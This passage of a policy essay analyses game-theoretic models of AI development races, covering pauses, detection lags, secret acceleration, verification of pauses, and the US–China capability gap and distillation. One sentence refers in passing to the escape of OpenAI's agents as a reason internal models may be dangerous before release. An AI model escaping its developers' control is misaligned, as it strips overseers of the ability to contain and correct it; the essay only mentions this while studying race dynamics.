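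Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to find a minimum payoff for each firm. A firm can always secure at least the value of racing, whatever its rival does. A firm that pauses earlier can therefore count on its rival to protect the profits the rival expects later, which guarantees the pausing firm more than racing would. The rival can use this higher guarantee in the same way at a still earlier date, and repeating the argument raises the guarantees toward a limit. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that profits fall below this limit. This puts an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, even if the firms coordinate on a bad equilibrium.

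This protection is limited because the bound requires safety to advance at more than half the firms' top speed and the discount rate to exceed α. It therefore does not cover the worked case, where safety advances at exactly half. The protection also depends on how much the rival fears for its own profits. A pausing firm can still lose most of its market to a rival that advances only as far as it finds the danger acceptable.

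### The threat of renewed racing

A firm's ability to speed up again can help restrain its rival. Suppose both firms follow what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, in which each firm paces until either one speeds up, and then races forever. In the worked example, two firms that are level in the race each get a payoff of 0.4 if both pace. If one speeds up, its rival does the same at once, and the firm that sped up first gets 0.3448, about 14 percent less.

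A threat works only if the firm making it would carry it out. In the middle range, the threat to race forever is credible because racing is each firm's best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a version of this result for a wider class of profit functions. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers it to permanent racing at every capability level they will reach. Above the upper cutoff, the threat to race forever is no longer credible, but firms in the pacing pattern don't need it because the danger alone restrains them.

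In the July model, firms stop at the ceiling because nobody can restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stopping were reversible, the same threat to resume could either keep the race going past the ceiling or lead firms to stop well before it, closer to the date that would be best for both. Which outcome occurs depends on the firms' expectations.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a leader's commitment to full safety helps only if something binds the leader to it. In the September model, a leader that could never resume could no longer discourage the rival from racing. A brief lapse can achieve much more in the race of Armstrong and colleagues, where a slightly lower safety level can win everything, than in the September model, where a firm that speeds up gains almost nothing before its rival responds.

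A developer that pauses might want to commit firmly enough that its rival does not fear a sudden restart, while keeping enough capacity to respond if the rival takes advantage. Holding computing power and staff ready preserves the threat of a response, but the rival could also read it as preparation to race.

*The IAEA Solution* applies a similar idea to a leader that wants a weaker rival to stay out of a race for a risky new technology such as AI. If the leader paid the rival to hold back, the rival would fall further behind each year until it was too weak to race effectively and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A rival that foresees this refuses the deal. If the leader instead shares technology it has already tested, the rival remains able to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep the deal. The paper's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under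 which countries receive civilian nuclear technology in return for not pursuing weapons. About 40 countries are able to develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

### Profit and total risk

The choice that is profitable for a firm can be very different from the one that lowers total risk. In the worked case, slowing down against a rival that always races costs the leader money but delays the danger by 0.2 units of time. After one unit of time, the probability that a disaster has occurred is 64 percent with the slowdown and 80 percent without it. Since the firms then race forever, disaster is eventually certain either way. The slowdown only delays disaster, and the value of that delay depends on what people outside the two firms could do with the extra time.

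A moderate hazard can also be more dangerous than a high one. With a constant hazard of 0.4 above the threshold and the other numbers as before, racing is the only equilibrium, and the probability of disaster is 33 percent after one unit of time and 55 percent after two. With a hazard of 1.2, pacing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold never face danger. Firms restrain themselves when the hazard threatens enough of their profits, but that may require a much higher hazard than society would accept.

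The firms in both models count only their own lost profits, not harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that more firms would pace if they counted social losses. A government that weighed the deaths of its citizens would therefore stop earlier than these firms, unless it saw a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster.

Cooperation between firms does not always lower risk. In the middle range, if the hazard is constant and each firm's own progress is profitable enough relative to the discount rate and the danger, both firms can profit more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing permanently. Each accepts the danger the other creates because its own turn will come. Permanent pacing would involve no danger, so taking turns raises risk.

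### What changes in a less orderly race

Both models describe a race between equal players. Each firm has the same top speed, so a leader that races can never lose its lead, and if it pauses, the follower closes the gap at top speed. In Gan's model, the following country has less computing power than the leader and needs 12 months to catch it once it stops. With equal computing power and the same six-month lag, the follower would need only 4.4 months. A paused leader therefore has more time to see how a weaker rival responds. But a weaker rival's threat to resume racing is also less effective, because resuming would harm the leader less. In Gan's model, as in the September one, both sides racing remains an equilibrium even when both would gain from restraint.

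The model's firms also agree on the hazard rate, whereas AI developers disagree widely about it. In the worked case, a firm that believed the effective hazard was 0.4 would prefer to race even if it were certain its rival would pace forever. One such firm is enough to prevent lasting restraint. Disagreement about the danger could therefore be harder to overcome than mistrust, because a rival's promise to pause would not change the optimistic firm's choice.

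In the September model, safety improves at a steady rate regardless of what the firms do. A real pause could speed up safety progress, as in Gan's scenario, where the freed computing power goes to safety research. That would favor pacing. But a pause could also slow safety progress if researchers need newer AI systems to learn how to control them, which would favor racing.

In both models, being ahead brings a firm higher profits but never lets it defeat its rival for good. If a short burst of racing could produce a decisive military advantage, a rival that raced in response would be too late, and restraint would be harder to sustain. The firms in the models also cannot attack each other, whereas states can, as Katzke and Futerman warn. The possibility of attack could deter a country from racing during its rival's pause, but it would also add a new source of catastrophe.

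## What each side can see of the other

Fudenberg and Koh's results in the previous section assume that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Real developers do most of their work in private, so a rival may not know how capable a developer's best system is, how fast it is advancing, or whether an announced pause is real. Better information about capability can make a race more dangerous, while better information about speed and pauses usually makes restraint easier. But information about speed and pauses can also tempt a developer to wait for its rival to stop first.

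### Knowing how capable the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues reported that information increases the risk of disaster, a result they called surprising. They compared teams that know no team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Suppose two teams race, each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and the team with the higher c − s finishes first.

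If neither team knows any capability, both choose the same safety level, s. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, d, raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it, where e is enmity. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it d/2. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(2e)

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses

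s = x/(1 + e)

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/e, as before. The table gives the average total risk for an enmity of 0.9.

| Range of capabilities | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 1.8 | 0% | 37% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are can't tell whether dropping precautions would change the outcome. It is also the least realistic case, since developers test their own models.

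The other two columns differ less. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which drop most of their precautions in the hope that the rival is weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, the danger comes from teams that discover they are nearly level. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls in inverse proportion to the square of the range, while the chance that they are nearly level falls only in inverse proportion to the range itself. Openness is therefore slightly safer in the first row and more dangerous in the second.

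### When openness makes a race safer

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the smallest advantage guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* adds luck to the same race. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a small advantage matters. If one state's c − s is 0.1 higher than the other's, that state wins 65 percent of the time when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20.

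In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, open information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In the extreme case where luck plays no part, the formulas above give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is open or private. With these numbers, openness therefore does the most harm in highly decisive races where luck still plays some part.

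The more luck affects who wins the race, the better openness compares with secrecy. Luck reduces what a state gains by cutting corners, and two nearly level states that can see each other's capability respond by becoming much more careful. Weak states that know only their own capability respond less, so risk falls more slowly under secrecy.

Openness also helps when it reveals a large gap, because both sides then compete less, but it does harm when it reveals that two bitter rivals are nearly level in a race that a small advantage will decide. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long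 a bomb would take, and it put speed ahead of some safety concerns. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capability is safer early in the race than near its end.

The Cold War provides an example of each effect. The United States had given its satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. In the missile race, the harm came from secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4.

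Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. The cases show how information changed each side's effort, but not how it changed the probability of an accident.

The comparison between open and private information also assumes that only the winner's project is dangerous. If the loser's project is dangerous too, states take fewer precautions, whatever they know about each other, because those precautions also benefit their rivals.

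If a leader considering a pause publishes its capability, the effect depends on the size of its lead. A follower that learns it is far behind may stop trying to win. But as the pause reduces the lead, the follower would learn from the same disclosure how few precautions it needs to drop to finish first. The leader might then prefer to hide its capability, which would make its pause harder to prove.

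### A stop that the rival has not noticed

In the versions of the *Racing to Ruin* model described so far, a firm notices at once when its rival stops. The paper also studies firms that learn of a stop late. A firm that has stopped falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger remains because the rival is still advancing the frontier. Stopping benefits a firm only if its rival notices soon enough and then stops too.

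The simplest case has a constant hazard rate, λ. As before, α is the profit growth from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and r is the discount rate. The rival notices a stop at rate ω, so the average detection lag is 1/ω. The hazard rate is larger than α, so a firm stops as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped. All values below are expected discounted profits divided by the firm's current profit rate.

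If both firms race forever, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. Racing is therefore worth

1/(r + λ − α + β)

If one firm stops, its profits shrink at rate β until the rival notices. The rival then stops, the danger ends, and the first firm's profits stay constant, which makes them worth 1/r times their level at that moment. Adding the profits before and after detection gives

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω)

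Stopping first is worth more than racing forever if

ω > rα/(λ − α + β)

With r = 0.1, λ = 0.4, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the right side is 0.1, so the average lag must be shorter than 10 units of time. (The paper formally requires r to be greater than α − β, and here the two are equal. All the values still come out finite.)

| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first | Value of racing forever | Probability of disaster after the stop |
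|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 44% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 89% |

The average wait for a disaster in this example is 2.5 units, so a lag of 10 is four times as long. The firm would accept such a long lag because racing forever is certain to end in disaster, and even a 20 percent chance of lasting safety is worth a lot to it.

A firm will tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. If the hazard rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the longest lag it will accept rises from 10 to about 17. A more impatient firm will tolerate less lag, because the reward for stopping comes later. If the hazard stays at 0.4 but the discount rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the limit falls from 10 to about 3.3.

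In the last row, a firm would refuse a pause that would lower total risk. With an average lag of 20, stopping cuts the probability of disaster from 100 to 89 percent, but the firm expects more profit from racing.

When the detection lag is longer than the limit, racing forever is an equilibrium, though there may also be equilibria in which the firms stop. When the lag is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, because it gains ground before it learns that the other has stopped. In the general version of the model, this can push the frontier past the ceiling at which firms with full visibility would have stopped. Faster detection reduces the overshoot because it shrinks what a firm gains by stopping second but not the danger the delay poses to both.

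In this analysis, a signal that a rival has stopped is always correct, and a firm that has stopped can never restart. A firm that has received no signal can't tell whether its rival is still developing, because news of a stop may not have reached it. In practice, an announced pause may also be false or temporary, so a real developer may not stop as soon as it hears of one.

### When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop

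*Racing to Ruin* next supposes that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. Neither firm knows which type the other is. A crazy type need not be irrational in the everyday sense, since a developer that saw no danger in AI would behave the same way.

A rational firm can stop at the same time as a rational rival would, keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, stop first and hope that the rival notices and follows, or race forever.

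The table gives the value of each option, with the same numbers as before, for a firm that thinks there is a one-in-three chance its rival is rational.

| Average detection lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.29 | 4.17 | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 4.38 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 4.29 | 4.52 | 2.62 | 2.50 |

With a lag of 5, stopping together is better than waiting for proof, so two rational firms can both stop at once. But if each expects the other to race, neither wants to stop first, and both race forever. The paper calls this situation medium trust, because either outcome is possible.

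Cutting the lag to 3 makes the outcome worse. A firm that waits for proof that the other has stopped now gets it sooner and takes less risk in the meantime, so waiting becomes better than stopping together. But if both firms wait, neither stops and neither gets proof. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so every equilibrium leads to disaster. This counts as low trust, even though the firms are just as likely to be rational as before.

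With a lag of 2, a rational rival would notice an early stop so quickly that stopping first is better than racing forever. This condition, called high trust, makes endless racing less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the model, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 73 percent. If each firm thought the other had a two-thirds chance of being rational, the limit would be below 5 percent.

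Detection therefore has to improve enough to make stopping first worthwhile. In this example, neither firm ever stops when the lag is between about 2.4 and 3.75, but stopping is possible at shorter or longer lags. The range is different in the paper's own example, about 0.6 to 2.3, because the hazard is higher and each firm thinks its rival is only about 8 percent likely to be rational.

Even instant detection does not completely remove the need for trust. With the numbers in the table, a firm that expects its rival to race until it sees proof will stop first only if the rival is at least 12.5 percent likely to be rational.

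The effect on total risk depends on whether the firms are right to doubt each other's rationality. In this model, a single firm that never stops makes disaster certain. If each firm has a one-third chance of being rational, both are rational one time in nine, so total risk falls at best from 100 to 89 percent. If both are rational but doubt each other, stopping together removes the danger.

A developer that pauses unilaterally can show its rival that it is not a crazy type, meaning one that would never stop, as long as the rival can see that the pause is real. A promise to pause would not show this, because a crazy type could make the same promise. The pausing developer still knows no more about its rival than it did before, and waiting to find out puts it at a disadvantage.

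### Acceleration behind closed doors

A developer may also claim to hold back while speeding up in secret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh analyze this with a fixed delay, L, between building a model and releasing it. They assume that each firm sees only its rival's released models, and that a model brings neither profit nor danger until its release.

Suppose both firms are pacing, and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices nothing until the first faster model comes out, after a time L. The rival then starts racing too, but its faster models take another L to reach the market. By then the cheating firm has a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress and 1 is full speed. Both firms now race equally fast, so the cheating firm keeps this lead until a disaster happens.

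The worked example from the previous section had α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold, the formula for the value of cheating becomes

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

where e is the base of natural logarithms. Pacing is worth 0.4. If the rival could see and respond immediately, cheating would be worth only 0.345. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that. At this limit, the cheating firm gets a lead of about 0.3, which makes its profits 84 percent higher than under pacing by the time the rival's faster models arrive.

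The model's units don't correspond to months or years, so 0.61 is not a target for regulators. It is more informative that the limit rises with the hazard, from about 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7 to 0.87 at 0.95. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is 1 or more, because the danger alone makes cheating unprofitable. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms would rather race than pace, so pacing fails even with a very short lag.

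Safety research can partly make up for poor visibility. If safety progresses at 0.6 instead of 0.5, pacing can continue at a hazard of 0.9, however long the lag. A firm that cheats then gains less ground on a rival that is pacing, while each step above the safety threshold is as dangerous as before.

These results depend on internal models being harmless until release, which the escape of OpenAI's agents calls into question. If hidden models are already dangerous, secret racing is less attractive to a firm that fears for its own profits, but it exposes everyone else to a danger they do not know about.

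### Verification near the end of a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that verification makes a race more stable early on but less stable near the end. Tan makes this claim in a policy discussion and doesn't prove it formally, but the payoffs in his model can be used to check it.

If reliable monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy AGI for a long time, the leader has no need to hurry. In the earlier example, the prize was 20, the cost of deploying was 10 and the loss from a catastrophe was 100. A leader with an 80 percent chance of controlling its AGI expected −14 from deploying, and did so only because it expected −20 from waiting for its rival. If it uses the extra time to raise its chance of control to 95 percent, it can expect +4 from deploying.

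Tan assumes that the chance of losing control shrinks exponentially with research time, so reaching a 95 percent chance of keeping control takes a little under twice as long as reaching 80 percent. If reaching 80 percent took four years, the leader would need about three and a half more. Monitoring would have to show that the rival was at least that far from deployment.

As the leader gets close to AGI, the follower can see from the same monitoring that it is about to lose. Tan fears that the follower would then deploy an unsafe system in self-defense. If each side has a 60 percent chance of controlling its AGI, the follower expects −38 from deploying first and −40 from waiting, so it deploys.

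But this depends on how safe the follower thinks the leader is. If the leader has a 95 percent chance of keeping control and the follower knows it, waiting is worth −5, and the follower would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 75. Verification that covers safety as well as capability could therefore prevent the sprint that Tan predicts. It is less likely to work on a state that considers defeat almost as bad as a catastrophe, because such a state would value winning much more.

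Tan's remedy combines verification with a share of the prize for the loser. When each side has a 60 percent chance of control, a state prefers to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 16.7. Giving the loser 20 percent of the prize raises this threshold to 27.8, so neither side would rush to deploy for a prize of 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that openness becomes more dangerous toward the end of a race, but in their model the reason is that nearly level rivals drop precautions once a small advantage is enough to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden acceleration, more visibility never makes pacing harder to sustain, because no firm wins permanently and each always has time to respond. So whether a developer should show its progress near the end of a race depends on whether the race will have a permanent winner.

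### What outsiders can check in 2026

Released models are the easiest evidence to obtain, since a rival can test them directly. They are also the weakest evidence of a developer's current speed, because the developer may have a much better model that it has not released. If the developer describes that model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, rivals learn about its capability sooner than they would from a release, but they have to take the developer's word for it. A lack of new releases doesn't prove that a developer has paused, since a delayed release looks the same from outside.

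Fudenberg and Koh suggest closing this gap with embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company and can follow its internal research. They name METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, as an example. An evaluator who reported a sudden acceleration before release would shorten or remove the lag in their model. A company could therefore benefit from admitting one despite losing some secrecy, because its rival would have less reason to fear hidden progress and more reason to keep pacing.

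METR piloted an assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. The report covered February and March 2026 and came out on May 19, at least seven weeks after the period it described. Occasional reports like this can document the gap between internal and released systems, but a rival needs more frequent information to know whether a pause is still in force.

Evaluators could in principle check a company's capability, its speed and whether it has really paused, provided the company shows them all of its projects and lets them report what they find. They could also limit the harm from openness about capability by confirming that training has stopped without revealing how good the latest model is. A nearly level rival would then know less about how far it needed to cut corners.

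Monitoring computing power could provide a check that relies less on a company's cooperation. Tan includes it in his proposed verification system, along with independent safety audits and requirements that developers be able to explain how their models work. Chips and data centers are physical, so they are easier to inspect than ideas. But the amount of computing power a developer uses isn't enough to show that it has paused. In Gan's two versions of a pause, the computing power goes to customers or to safety research, so all the chips may stay busy. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and even then they could miss improvements in methods that need little computing power.

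Methods for verifying a pause were still incomplete in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 people signed an open letter calling on Washington to support international work on tools for pacing AI development.

A developer that pauses alone can open its own laboratories and data centers to inspection, which shortens the time its rival needs to confirm the pause, but it can't force the rival to do the same. If the rival races in secret, the paused developer may learn of it only when the rival releases a better model. By then, the paused developer may be too far behind for a threat to resume racing to have much effect.

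## How much the rival's progress depends on the leader

How long a paused developer stays ahead depends partly on where its rival's progress comes from. In most race models, the follower has its own speed and keeps it when the leader stops. Gan's model, in which the follower copies from the leader, is an exception.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, called this kind of gain "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A follower can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, read about methods the leader has already tried, or steal the leader's model.

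### A simple model of catching up

The following model is an illustration and not a published result. The leader's capability rises by 1 unit a month, and the follower's rises by

u + kG

where G is the lead, u is the follower's own speed and k is what it gains each month from every unit of lead. A larger lead gives the follower more to copy, so the lead settles where the two speeds are equal:

G = (1 − u)/k

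If u is 0.5 and the lead has settled at 7 months, k is about 0.071, and half of the follower's speed comes from drafting. When the leader stops, the follower still has 7 months of progress to copy, but it slows down as it closes in. It catches up after

(1/k) × ln(1 + kG/u)

months, or about 9.7. A follower that kept the leader's speed would need only 7. The table shows how the answer changes with the follower's own speed, for the same lead of 7 months.

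| Follower's own speed (u) | Gain from drafting (k) | Months to catch a paused leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.036 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.107 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.129 | 17.9 |

Gan's follower, which is six months behind and needs twelve to catch up, corresponds to a u of about 0.2.

Drafting matters even more after the rival has caught up, because the rival then has nobody to copy. With a u of 0.5, it continues at half the leader's old speed. Two years after the leader stops, the capability frontier has advanced by about 7 units, compared with 17 if the rival had kept the leader's speed and 24 without a pause. If the danger depends on the frontier and the rival depends on the leader, a pause therefore gains much more time than the size of the lead suggests.

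Amodei uses a stricter rule in an essay that Zilan Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The rule is correct if the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader (the first row of the table), but too strict if it does.

### How far behind China is

The 7 months in the example is the average gap between American and Chinese models in an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one capability score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months, and it was longest in May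 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The scores are imprecise. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a range of 141.0 to 147.2. That range includes the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, although by Epoch's main estimate no Chinese model had yet passed o3.

Epoch also dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the true American lead because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are ChinaTalk's own estimate, and its headline figure of 6 to 7 months excludes them.

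Estimates from 2026 are similar. NDTV reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint American and British assessment that put Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about six months behind in hacking ability, though Moonshot claimed that it was comparable to the best American models.

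The gap between American and Chinese models will usually look smaller than average when measured just after a major Chinese release. According to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released new models in the meantime.

### How much of the gap drafting closes

The effect of a pause depends on how the follower reached its position as well as on the size of the gap. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it did not draw on the leader's models. It adds Epoch's estimate of a 7-month gap to the about 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, attributes to distillation.

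According to ChinaTalk, IFP's estimate starts from the advantage in computing power that leading American companies have over their Chinese rivals, which is about 16 to 1, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used evidence such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model to estimate that distillation closes half of that lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips.

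The arithmetic is consistent if every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, and a fourfold gain is worth 6.5. But the result depends heavily on the starting ratio. IFP put the American advantage at about tenfold in an August 2026 report, which would give a lead of 10.8 months. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 percent. That is a ratio of 5.3, which would give a lead of only 7.8 months and leave little for drafting to explain. However, the Federal Reserve compared countries rather than their leading companies, so its ratio may understate the difference between those companies.

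Converting computing power into months adds uncertainty, because the conversion also depends on how fast software improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten.

The direct evidence on distillation is mixed. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, examines DeepSeek's training of smaller models on R1's answers. On a set of science questions, distillation achieved the same result as using several times more computing power in the first stage of training. On a set of mathematics problems, it was equivalent to using more than a hundred times more. Smaller models benefit less. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a large distilled model 72.6 percent and the smallest one 28.9 percent. Ho guesses that distillation shrinks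 a tenfold disadvantage several times but doesn't remove it.

Some AI developers think distillation matters less than this. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Beren adds that Chinese experts could write the data that companies now copy, though this would cost more. If so, losing access to American models would set Chinese companies back only temporarily.

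IFP's August report suggests that stopping distillation could add about 7 months to the American lead. But it attributes this figure to an American industry estimate, and American AI companies have an interest in stronger rules against copying. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, also thinks the gap could almost double.

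Even if IFP's figures are right, they don't determine how fast China would catch up during a pause. A country that is 13 months behind because it has fewer chips can still advance as fast as the leader if its computing power grows at the same rate. Suppose China's does, and drafting has cut its gap to 6.5 months. If China keeps the full benefit of what it has already copied, it would catch a paused leader in 6.5 months. If drafting always recovers half of the gap that China's own resources would leave, this benefit would shrink as China closed in, and catching up would take the full 13 months. The illustrative model's 9.7 months is near the middle of this range, although the model starts from a slightly larger lead.

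Recent attempts to stop distillation might eventually provide better evidence. Anthropic reported that its new defenses had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months. But the United States had also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, so it would be unclear which measure had caused a wider gap. The effect would also take time to appear. In the illustrative model, halving the gain from drafting eventually raises the lead from 7 to 14 months, but after three months it has reached only 7.7.

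### Three forms of restraint

A leader can slow its development, delay its releases or stop completely. The table shows the illustrative model's results for a year of each. In the second row, the leader works at three-quarters speed. In the third, it develops at full speed but holds each new AI model back six months longer than before, so the rival can learn only from older ones. A negative lead means the rival is ahead.

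| Leader's policy | Lead over a drafting rival | Lead over an independent rival | Advance of the frontier with a drafting rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 7.0 | 7.0 | 12 |
| Slower development | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Withheld releases | 9.8 | 7.0 | 12 |
| Full stop | −1.1 | −5.0 | 1.1 |

Withholding releases protects the lead best and can give defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't slow frontier development. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve or widen the true gap, and doesn't count them as pacing.

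This policy can easily look like a failure to an observer who compares only public models. During the first six months, the leader's true lead grows from 7 months to about 8, but its lead in public models shrinks from 7 months to about 2 because it releases nothing new.

When the leader slows down, a rival that depends on its progress slows down too. In the model, if the leader works at three-quarters speed, its lead over a dependent rival eventually settles at 3.5, and the rival never overtakes it as long as the leader's speed stays above u. An independent rival would catch up after 28 months. The smaller lead can also change how many precautions each side takes, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

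Limits on computing power may slow the leader less than they seem to. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability needs several times more computing power than the last, so a leader that gives up a large share of its computing power loses relatively little progress. IFP calculates that giving up half would set the leader back 3.25 months. If drafting still halved the gap between the leader and its rival, the lead would shrink from 6.5 to about 4.9 months.

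However, the safety benefit is limited for the same reason. If halving the leader's computing power sets it back by only 3.25 months, society gains only about that much time to prepare. To keep the leader at three-quarters speed, the limit would have to hold its computing power further and further below what it would otherwise have had.

Limits on automated research, in which AI systems develop their successors, could have a larger effect if automation is about to speed up progress sharply. IFP proposes moving computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work or serving customers. But if the leader stopped using its models for research and kept selling them, its rival could still use them for research.

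A rival can also keep distilling models already on sale. American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning, but ChinaTalk notes that customers who use a model for programming can still see its actions, such as editing a file or running a test. A rival can train on these actions, check the resulting code with tests and then improve its own model through reinforcement learning. During a full stop, the leader could prevent this only by restricting access to its existing models, which would lose it customers.

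### What a competitor can gain from a pause

The illustrative model holds the rival's own speed constant during the pause. But a pause could raise that speed by freeing up chips, customers or researchers for the rival.

The United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, according to IFP, but has only about ten times as much available. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others, rent some in foreign data centers and obtain some from foreign factories through intermediaries. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

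American companies would now buy almost any advanced chip that China doesn't. If a pause reduced their demand, chipmakers and data centers would have more reason to seek Chinese customers. IFP estimates that each doubling of China's computing power would move its progress forward by about three months. A pause therefore benefits China less if export controls stay in place, or if the paused companies keep using their chips for safety research and to serve existing customers.

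Customers who left a paused developer would bring a rival revenue that it could spend on development. The paused developer can keep selling its existing models, so it loses most of these customers only when a competitor offers something better or cheaper. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. If 5 percent of the American companies' revenue moved to the Chinese companies, Chinese revenue would rise by half.

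However, they may not be able to serve that many new customers. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that DeepSeek's low prices mean little while it has too few chips to serve many people. Free models avoid this limit because customers can run them on their own computers. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that permissive licenses and low prices are speeding up the worldwide use of Chinese AI. But free downloads bring developers little money, so they would do more to spread Chinese models than to pay for new ones.

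Researchers seem less likely to move to China. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. She says American companies attract researchers with higher pay, more computing power and the chance to work at the frontier. A pause would remove part of that appeal for people who want to build the most capable systems. If only one American company paused, those people could move to another without leaving the country.

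Theft could eliminate the lead. IFP warns that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. If the leader keeps advancing, a stolen model is out of date within months, but a paused leader's best model remains worth stealing for as long as the pause lasts. A rival that steals it on the first day catches up immediately and can then move ahead at its own speed. Better security therefore matters more during a pause than during a race.

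Published methods also remain useful after the leader stops. Ho describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, from limited public information within seven months of its release.

### Rivals that do more than follow

Chinese companies also make discoveries of their own. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in research on model efficiency. ChinaTalk and Ho reply that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and that American companies can copy Chinese methods too, especially when Chinese developers publish them. These are good reasons to doubt that efficiency alone explains how China has kept up. They are weaker evidence about how China would do during a pause, because companies that can copy a discovery have little reason to make it themselves, and so may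 be able to discover more on their own than they have so far.

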